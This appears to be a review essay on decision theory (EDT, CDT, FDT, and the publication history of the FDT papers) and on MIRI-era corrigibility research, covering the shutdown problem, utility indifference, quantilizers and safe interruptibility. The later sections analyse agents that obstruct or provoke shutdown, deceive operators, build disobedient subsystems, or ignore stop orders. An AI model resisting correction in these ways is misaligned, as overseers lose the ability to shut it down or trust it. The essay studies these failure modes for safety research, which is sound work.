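According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Robert Nozick presented it to philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor, who has already left, put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind.

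Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. If the agent learns that she has taken only box B, she can be 99% sure that it is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. If she learns that she has taken both boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000, so she takes only box B.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the chance that it is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents who use CDT nearly always find box B empty. Many causal decision theorists accept this and reply that the predictor rewards irrational people.

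EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. If smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000, the evidential calculation is the same as before, and an agent who uses EDT gives up smoking to avoid evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who uses CDT smokes, because her choice doesn't affect whether she has it.

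Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this example is "badly confused", since a population of EDT agents would contain no smokers and so no correlation. They prefer a blackmail case, in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even though the payment has no effect on whether there are termites. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly, although some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own motives will avoid such mistakes.

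### Functional decision theory

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does, she cooperates, because the twin will reach the same conclusion she does.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because they compute the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and choosing a green one would not have changed the other's colour. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator because she has a model of the agent's reasoning, while the lesion is merely correlated with the agent's choice,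 as the two colours are with each other. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

The three theories differ in what the agent should maximize. V is the value of the outcome, a is an action, and x is what the agent has observed. P is her beliefs, and G is a graph of what depends on what. do(X = a) means setting X to a, updating everything that depends on X according to the graph, and leaving everything else unchanged.

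| Theory | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| EDT | expected V, given x and the fact that the action is a |
| CDT | expected V, given x and do(action = a) |
| FDT | expected V, given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) |

In the last row, the observation x has moved inside the function. An FDT agent asks what would follow if her procedure output a on seeing x, without narrowing her beliefs to the worlds in which she sees x. One consequence may be that she doesn't see x at all.

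This has a strange result when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees the million can take $1,001,000 with certainty, and under both CDT and EDT she should. The FDT agent instead compares two procedures for what to do on seeing both boxes full. One-boxing earns about $990,000 on average and two-boxing about $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone warned in advance would want to commit to doing the same, and that if committing is rational, so is acting as though one had committed.

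FDT depends on supposing something impossible. A function that returns "one-box" on some input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, yet FDT has to consider what would follow if it returned something else. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and there is no accepted account of how to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is probably a contradiction. Their own calculations assume a correct graph, which they don't know how to construct.

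### Two attempts at the AGI conference

Two years earlier, MIRI had published a paper on this gap, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). It appeared at the same AGI conference as the paper on reflective AIXI. *Two Attempts* concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 blog post.

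The first attempt adapts the causal graphs that statisticians use for CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the graph has a node for the algorithm, with arrows to both players' moves. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and earns 2, while setting it to "defect" earns 1.

The graph has to be constructed from a description of the world, though, and a realistic description consists of transistors or molecules, without identifying any algorithms. The method would have to recognize the agent's algorithm however the opponent's code is written, and it would also have to handle imperfect copies. For example, suppose the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1.6 on average and defecting earns 1.4, but the agent needs a graph that combines her algorithm with a source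 of chance to see this.

Even with the right nodes, there is no rule for how a change at one node should affect the others. The change clearly affects a program defined as "do what the agent does 80% of the time", but Soares and Fallenstein don't know how it should affect a program that merely tends to agree with the agent, or an opponent with a rough model of her.

The second attempt dispenses with the graph and searches for proofs, as FairBot does. The environment is a program E that contains the agent's program A. The procedure works as follows:

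1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome in turn, go through the actions and look for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that if A chooses this action, E produces this outcome.
3. Return the first action for which there is such a proof, or a default action if there is none.

Against an identical program, no proof exists that either move earns 3. The procedure then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating earns it, and cooperates. It doesn't have to locate the agent in the environment, because the proofs already link the agent's actions to outcomes. Like the original FairBot, it needs an oracle to report when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action and don't expect anyone to run the procedure. It also fails if the outcome depends on chance, since no proof can then link an action to a single outcome.

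The procedure fails more seriously in a simple case. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program A always returns Low. Someone asks the procedure which action would be best for A. Peano Arithmetic can prove that A doesn't choose Med. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so Peano Arithmetic can also prove "if A chooses Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it returns Med.

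The failure disappears when A is the procedure itself, by an argument in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's unreviewed 2014 report. If there were a proof that the procedure doesn't choose some action, there would also be a proof that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then choose either that action, which is a contradiction, or another action proved to lead to the best outcome. So either it gets the best outcome or no such misleading proofs exist. Soares and Fallenstein are still uneasy about a definition of the best action that works for one program but fails for others.

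### What the short version left out

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as an extended version of the conference paper. The AGI referees saw both attempts in full, with examples that anyone can check by hand, and a condensed form of Benson-Tilsen's argument.

They did not see the argument that an AI system couldn't be left to repair its own decision theory. Suppose an agent that uses CDT knows that someone will copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it has reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate. Afterwards it has no such reason, because it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will correct how it responds to predictions made after the rewrite, but not to those based on earlier information.

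Soares and Fallenstein turn this into a blackmail case. A researcher steals the original source code of a wealthy AI agent that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he concludes from the code that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse. But it believes that nothing it does now can affect the researcher's analysis of its old code, so it sees no benefit in refusing and a large loss if he releases the virus. Depending on how the causal graph is drawn, it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

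As a remedy, they propose that the agent choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, before taking its actual observation into account. The agent should also treat every instance of its algorithm as making the same choice. The AGI paper hardly mentions policies and addresses only which action is best.

The preprint contains another awkward case, from Slepnev. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is 10 or less, each receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who knows that the program can predict him writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. The program gets less money because it is better at predicting, and Soares and Fallenstein have no solution.

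### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized among philosophers in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a decision problem in which Death predicts people perfectly, surviving is worth $1,000,000, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000.

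| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Since Death is never wrong, only the outcomes worth $0 and −$1,000 can occur. An FDT agent imagines Death's appointment book changing along with her decision, so she compares these two outcomes and stays. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what an EDT agent would do, but their formula implies that she stays too, because fleeing proves that Death will be in Aleppo.

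An agent who uses CDT can't settle on a choice. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better by nearly a million dollars, but once she expects to flee, staying looks better. James Joyce proposes that she deliberate until she is indifferent. If q is her probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying seems worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and fleeing q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which are equal when q is 0.5005. She then uses a source of apparent randomness to stay with probability 50.05% and flee with probability 49.95%. Because Death can predict that source, she dies either way, and about half the time she also loses the $1,000 that fleeing costs.

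Yudkowsky and Soares think she makes the more telling mistake when someone offers her, for $1, a coin toss that even Death can't predict. Using it would give her a real 50% chance of survival. But at q = 0.5005, each of her existing options seems to her to be worth $499,500, and so does the coin toss, after allowing for the cost of the journey. She therefore declines to pay the dollar, choosing as if she had an even chance of surviving without the coin, even though she believes she will certainly die without it.

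Gibbard and Harper think the man has no stable choice, because whichever city he picks, he would have lived had he picked the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think he would have died there too, because Death would also have gone to that city. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs alone can't resolve it.

### From the workshop to the journal

Soares and Levinstein named their paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), after the story. MIRI's date for the first version, 18 March 2017, is the date of the draft. The paper gives the dates of the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle as 26 to 28 May. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted the paper in November 2019 and published it in volume 117, issue 5.

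The 2017 and published abstracts of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2020) make nearly the same claims, but the published one drops the word "fatal" from the 2017 claim that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples". The word is still in a manuscript with the journal's abbreviation in its file name, which suggests a late change. The change matters a little, because a theory can survive a counterexample if its defenders explain the case away or accept the odd verdict.

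Both abstracts mention new counterexamples, including one in which the best action is causally dominated, meaning that another action would do better whatever the facts outside the agent's control. In the original Damascus problem, neither city dominates the other, because each is the better choice if Death goes to the other. The dominance case is a harder test for causal decision theorists, who think taking a dominated action is plainly a mistake.

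The published paper defends FDT, and its abstract presents FDT as a new theory that solves the counterexamples to both rivals at once. Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim in their preprint, that FDT appears to beat both rivals in every fair problem. A reader could accept the published abstract and still think that FDT has counterexamples of its own. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence in both papers, so the journal did not require a finished theory of counterpossibles.

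### The rejected paper

Yudkowsky and Soares posted their paper on arXiv in October 2017. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that he refereed it for an unnamed philosophy journal and advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions. By his account, the editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. The rejection came no later than January 2019, when readers began commenting on his post.

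Schwarz normally keeps his reports to himself. He published most of this one because the paper's authors are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble winning over philosophers. He thinks the theory is wrong, but says this played no part in his recommendation, since the papers he reads in journals rarely convince him.

### Schwarz's case against the theory

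Schwarz's main example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the situation will never come up again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

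Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, and their arithmetic shows how extreme Schwarz's example has to be. Their blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of mistakenly targeting someone who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. If Schwarz's victim also stands to lose $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse to hand over $1 only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. Victims who refuse would therefore be very rare, but each would lose $1,000,000 to save $1, and Schwarz is asking what that person should do.

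Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He then considers the claim that FDT agents do better. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, if two people both see a million dollars, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent sees a million dollars. Schwarz thinks an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime can reasonably count this, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational.

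Even an engineer might be able to keep CDT and give the agent different values. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride will expose a blackmailer however much it harms her. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but people almost never face that problem.

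His most original example is called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT advises him to have them. An agent who follows CDT doesn't have children and lives a better life.

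### The defenders' answers

A commenter whom Schwarz addresses as artifax replied that these cases are either impossible or unlikely. If predictions are perfect, nobody blackmails an FDT agent, and a CDT agent never sees a full box. If predictions are good but imperfect, the cases in which FDT does badly are rarer than those in which it does well. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors, and that he agrees about the averages for purely selfish agents. He prefers to compare how well the theories do in a wide range of problems "no matter how these problems came about", but admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

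On Procreation, artifax argued that if every father in the line had followed FDT with certainty, each would have had children only because his own father faced the same choice, so the chain could never have started. Without certainty, FDT still makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Which theory does better seems to depend on whom one counts. Among people who exist and face the choice, those who follow CDT have better lives, and artifax's reply works only if people who would never have been born also count. Counting them is harder to accept than averaging over possible blackmail victims, who exist whatever they decide.

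Another defender, dxu, replied on the forum LessWrong, and a reader of Schwarz's blog quoted the reply to him. According to dxu, a person who seems to be facing blackmail can't assume that she is real. She may be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and her decision settles which she is. On this view, choosing as FDT advises makes sense. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He sees roughly what dxu has in mind, but he sees no argument that it matters to rational choice.

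Schwarz also mentioned someone who punishes agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had already dealt with this by restricting their claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not how she decides. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. If someone punishes everyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

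### His case against the paper

Schwarz thought a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be placed correctly in the literature and support its point with coherent arguments. He thought this one made a significant point but failed to meet the other three standards.

Schwarz's first complaint is that the paper conflates two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Causal decision theorists already ask the first, and the ordinary answer is that the agent would get nothing if box B is empty. The questions clearly differ in the blackmail cases, because if FDT recommends refusing, the agent probably never gets the chance to refuse. Schwarz suggested using only the second question throughout, which would have improved the paper without changing the theory.

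He also complained that the paper says too little about counterpossibles, and the theory has the same gap. Mathematicians who suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, accept whatever follows from it, and any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked this way, box B would be empty, full and occupied by a round square all at once. Soares and Fallenstein had demonstrated this failure in 2015 with the program that always returns Low. Schwarz adds that an agent who supposes an impossibility while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. It is also unclear whether supposing a different output in one problem should change FDT's outputs in others.

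Joyce proved a representation theorem that derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also applies to FDT. But the theorem requires that supposing an action leaves the agent's probabilities coherent and makes her certain that she performs the action. FDT seems to violate the first condition in general and the second in the blackmail cases. A defender could keep FDT without the theorem, but would then need another argument for calling it an expected utility theory in Joyce's sense.

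Schwarz's remaining complaints are about scholarship. The paper failed to mention Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, which make similar proposals in response to similar cases. It treated familiar puzzles as proof that EDT and CDT fail, though most defenders of each theory deny that their theory gets those puzzles wrong. It claimed that an EDT agent who is certain to take some action must take it. This holds only if probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined, which many writers deny. Schwarz also denies that a causal decision theorist has to imagine an action changing while the agent's decision function stays the same.

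The arXiv text contains slips that another round of review might have caught. It gives the value of one-boxing as $999,000 in one place and $990,000 in another. In the blackmail example, the FDT agent pays at an error rate of 0.011%, even though refusing at that rate would cost only $110 on average. The intended figure was presumably 0.11%.

### Two papers, two decisions

The two papers presented the same theory, but too much else differed to treat the two decisions as an experiment. Soares worked on both papers. His co-author on the published one was an academic philosopher, with addresses at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois in 2017, while Yudkowsky works outside academia. Schwarz denies that this difference mattered. He blames the rejection mainly on a presentation that was less clear and accurate than it could have been, and adds that leading philosophy journals accept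 under 5% of submissions. He is describing his own reasons and what he understood of the editors' reasons, and the reports that *The Journal of Philosophy* received are not public. Both papers may have gone to the same journal.

Referees also had different kinds of claims to assess in the two papers. They could judge the main claim in the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by working through particular counterexamples. Yudkowsky and Soares defended a complete theory of rational choice, with a formal definition, a representation theorem and a general claim of superiority, and Schwarz's most damaging technical points concern these additions. The rejection is therefore stronger evidence against the longer paper's extra claims than against the idea the two papers share. The acceptance of *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows that this idea can meet a leading journal's standards, but a referee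 can agree that it does and still believe the theory is false.

Philosophers had said little about FDT in public before the journal accepted the paper. Earlier in 2019, William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationality community around LessWrong took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. He could point to only one public comment on it from an academic decision theorist. He had read a revised draft of the Damascus paper, but his critique addressed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.

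Schwarz thought their paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. MIRI's publication list still gives only the arXiv preprint.

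## Corrigibility and related proposals at AI ethics workshops

Decision theory covers how an agent should pursue its goals, but not what it should do if its designers gave it the wrong ones. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a corrigible AI system as one that lets its creators change it or switch it off and doesn't deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault, and builds only agents that are corrigible too.

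Most goals give an agent reasons to resist correction. An agent that maximizes a utility function U will usually get more of U if it keeps running and keeps U as its goal. It may learn that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, but it will still resist the change because it judges the change by U.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of adding a penalty for deception to U, because the agent would still gain by misleading people and so would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They want an agent that has no incentive to deceive.

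### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study a shutdown button as a small model of correction in general, and don't expect anyone to install their formulas in a real machine. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N is a first attempt at describing what they want, and may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

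1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Whether it works depends on how much utility the agent gets for shutting down. Suppose, for example, that the agent has three options:

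| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if nobody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 10% | 9 |
| Provoke the programmers | 90% | 9 |

If shutting down has a utility of 0, working normally has an expected utility of 5 and obstructing the button has 8.1, so the agent obstructs it. If shutting down has a utility of 20, working normally has 15 and provoking the programmers into pressing the button has 18.9, so the agent provokes them. In this example the agent works normally only if the utility of shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25, and the range narrows towards 10 as the agent loses less utility by interfering. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough utility for shutting down makes this kind of obstruction worthwhile and a high enough one makes provocation worthwhile. Provocation may be more dangerous, since an agent that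 can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get someone to press it.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues then try a formula that makes the agent indifferent to the button, adapted from a technique of Armstrong's. If a is the agent's first action, then

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

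E[U_N | no press, a] is the agent's expected utility under U_N if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The adjustment f(a) is this value minus the utility the agent expects from U_S for shutting down.

In the example, suppose shutting down is worth 1. If the agent works normally, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so it gets 1 + 9 = 10 if the button is pressed, the same as if it isn't. If it obstructs the button or provokes the programmers, f is 8 and it gets 9 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore works normally, however likely a press is. After a press, f is fixed and no longer affects the agent's choice, so the agent does what U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

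### Two failures

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to keep its subsystems under control. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. U_N is 9.9 if the software obeys the shutdown button and 10 if it doesn't. If the software doesn't obey and someone presses the button, the machines keep going and U_S is −1,000. But f then rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the penalty exactly. The agent therefore gets 10 from the disobedient software with or without a press, and chooses it to gain 0.1.

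Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it were sure nobody would press it. Such a maximizer has no use for a shutdown mechanism, so the fifth condition conflicts with the fourth. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so the agent may accept bad gambles.

The formula also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and f gives the agent the same 10, so the agent builds the arm.

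The same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and have itself shut down after every result except the best one. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button could commit itself to doing damage after a disappointing result, so that its programmers would shut it down. It would also want to stop people from pressing the button after good news, if necessary by changing the programmers.

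Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which makes an agent give up smoking to avoid evidence of a lesion. They suggest that reasoning about what an action would cause, rather than what it is evidence for, might solve the coin problem. They expect the subsystem problem to be harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

Shutdown is also hard to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues conclude that nobody has a solution, and that one may require giving up utility maximization. Researchers were still restating the five conditions in 2026.

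### The workshop and its archive

MIRI first issued *Corrigibility* as technical report 2014–6. On 18 October 2014, MIRI said that the AAAI workshop had accepted the paper. The paper includes all its proofs, which are short, so reviewers could check every theorem, unlike the TARK reviewers of logical induction.

The workshop was officially called Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, though MIRI lists it as the "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence Workshop". According to dblp's *AAAI Workshop* page, it was held in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. AAAI Press published its 14 papers under an ISBN as Technical Report WS-15-02. "Technical report" here means a volume of workshop papers, whereas MIRI's technical reports are in-house. AAAI still has a PDF of each paper in its online archive.

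*Corrigibility* seems never to have had a journal or main-conference version. MIRI's publication list includes only the workshop paper and the earlier report. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Armstrong worked at the time, lists it only as a workshop paper.

Armstrong also had a paper of his own at the same workshop, *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), on how to stop an agent that is learning its values from manipulating the process, for instance to keep the values it already has. He reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind.

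### Quantilizers

The workshop met again on 13 February 2016, in Phoenix, under the name AI, Ethics, and Society. According to dblp, AAAI Press published the papers as Technical Report WS-16-02. The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers as a talk and MIRI's other two papers as posters.

A quantilizer is an agent that limits how hard it optimizes. It starts from a base distribution γ, which might describe how likely a person is to take each available action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities that γ gives them. With q = 1 it samples from γ itself, and as q approaches 0 it acts more like a maximizer.

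Taylor's bound follows from how the sampling works. An action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under γ, and any action below it drops to zero. (An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ.

Suppose a trader would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them would crash the market and cost $1 million. The trader's expected cost is $1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing it, for an expected cost of $10,000. A maximizer might rank that plan first and choose it every time. The designers don't need to know which plan is dangerous, or even that one is. According to MIRI, quantilizing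 also has the highest expected utility of any strategy that limits costs in this way.

Taylor's design also addresses the old objection that an agent seeking only a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it.

But the guarantee depends on γ. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one every time. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated choices. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten choices can become 10^10 times as likely as under γ. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

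### Convergent instrumental goals

Soares and colleagues assumed that most goals give an agent reason to protect itself. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would seek certain things, such as resources, because these help achieve most goals. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals. For example, more computers would help an agent whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

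Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into a mathematical model for the 2016 workshop. In the model, the universe is divided into regions where an agent can take actions that use up or produce resources, and the agent's utility may depend on only some of the regions. They show, roughly, that if the agent can extract more resources from a region than it uses up doing so, and can use them to improve a region it cares about, then its best strategy is to extract them, even if it doesn't care what happens in the first region.

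The model supports Omohundro's claim about resources, but it contains no shutdown button or programmers, so it doesn't prove that agents resist correction. A similar argument applies, though, because an agent that has been switched off can't use resources. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best possible strategy, an assumption that Taylor's quantilizers drop.

### Learning what people want

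In "The Value Learning Problem", Soares argues that a machine may understand what its designers intended and still not act on it, because understanding an intention is different from having it as a goal. He discusses training a system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. The examples will be ambiguous in places, and the system should recognize this and ask its operators. He presents these as early ideas and doesn't offer a working method.

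MIRI dates the first version, technical report 2015–4, to 29 January 2015 and the workshop version to 5 March 2016. Soares presented it in July 2016 at the IJCAI workshop, officially called Ethics for Artificial Intelligence. The programme on the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* page ranges from trading software to law, but the committee included prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Vincent Conitzer. MIRI describes the 2018 book chapter as a reprint, so the book is not evidence of further review.

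Some researchers hoped that value learning would make an agent accept shutdown without a special formula. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine learns about them from what the person does. An order to stop is evidence that the machine's plan is bad, so it has a reason to obey.

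Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" shows that a machine's reason to obey a shutdown order can disappear if the programmers make a mistake. Suppose a machine thinks its plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and stopping is worth 0. An order to stop convinces it that the plan is worth −10, so it stops. Now suppose a programming error leaves it considering only +10 and +5. The order can lower its estimate only to +5, which is still better than stopping, so it continues. Carey argues that a shutdown command should work even when much of the system is wrong, for example as long as one small, carefully verified part is right.

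*Corrigibility* had made a similar point without a formal model. It describes a machine that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. The machine would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Carey's paper appeared at the AIES conference held in New Orleans in February 2018. The conference's *Program Guide* (2018) describes it as the first of its series. In the announcement, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, the organizers promised to publish the proceedings in the ACM Digital Library and scheduled their decisions for about six weeks after the submission deadline.

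Kosoy's "Delegative Reinforcement Learning", from the 2019 ICLR workshop, deals with mistakes that an agent can't undo. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Most performance guarantees assume either that the agent can start again after a failure or that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy drops both assumptions and lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid permanent mistakes. The main result bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, when it is choosing among finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions.

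### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* also concerns agents that learn by trial and error, but it appeared at a main conference, UAI 2016. The University of Oxford's repository lists it as peer reviewed and accepted on 6 May 2016.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn that going outside often earns no reward and decide to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

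Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. An interruption scheme has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy for the agent to follow during the interruption (such as stepping back from a cliff), and a probability θ_t. When the rule calls for an interruption at time t, the agent switches to the interruption policy with probability θ_t and otherwise follows its usual policy, π.

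Let V*_t be the reward that the agent could expect from time t onwards if it behaved optimally and nobody interrupted it again. Let V_t be what it would get by following π without further interruptions. Both start from the situation that the agent has actually reached, past interruptions included. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every interruption rule and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θ_t approaching 1 for which

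V*_t − V_t → 0

with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap approach zero. In other words, the agent must eventually act as well as if it expected no more interruptions, however many it has had.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from action a in state s. After the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

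| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) |
| Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ the agent actually takes next |

Here γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning updates its estimate using the value of the best next action, even if an interruption forces the agent to take another, so the interruption doesn't distort the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent can get from any state to any other, keeps trying every action in every state, and gradually stops exploring at random when nobody interrupts it.

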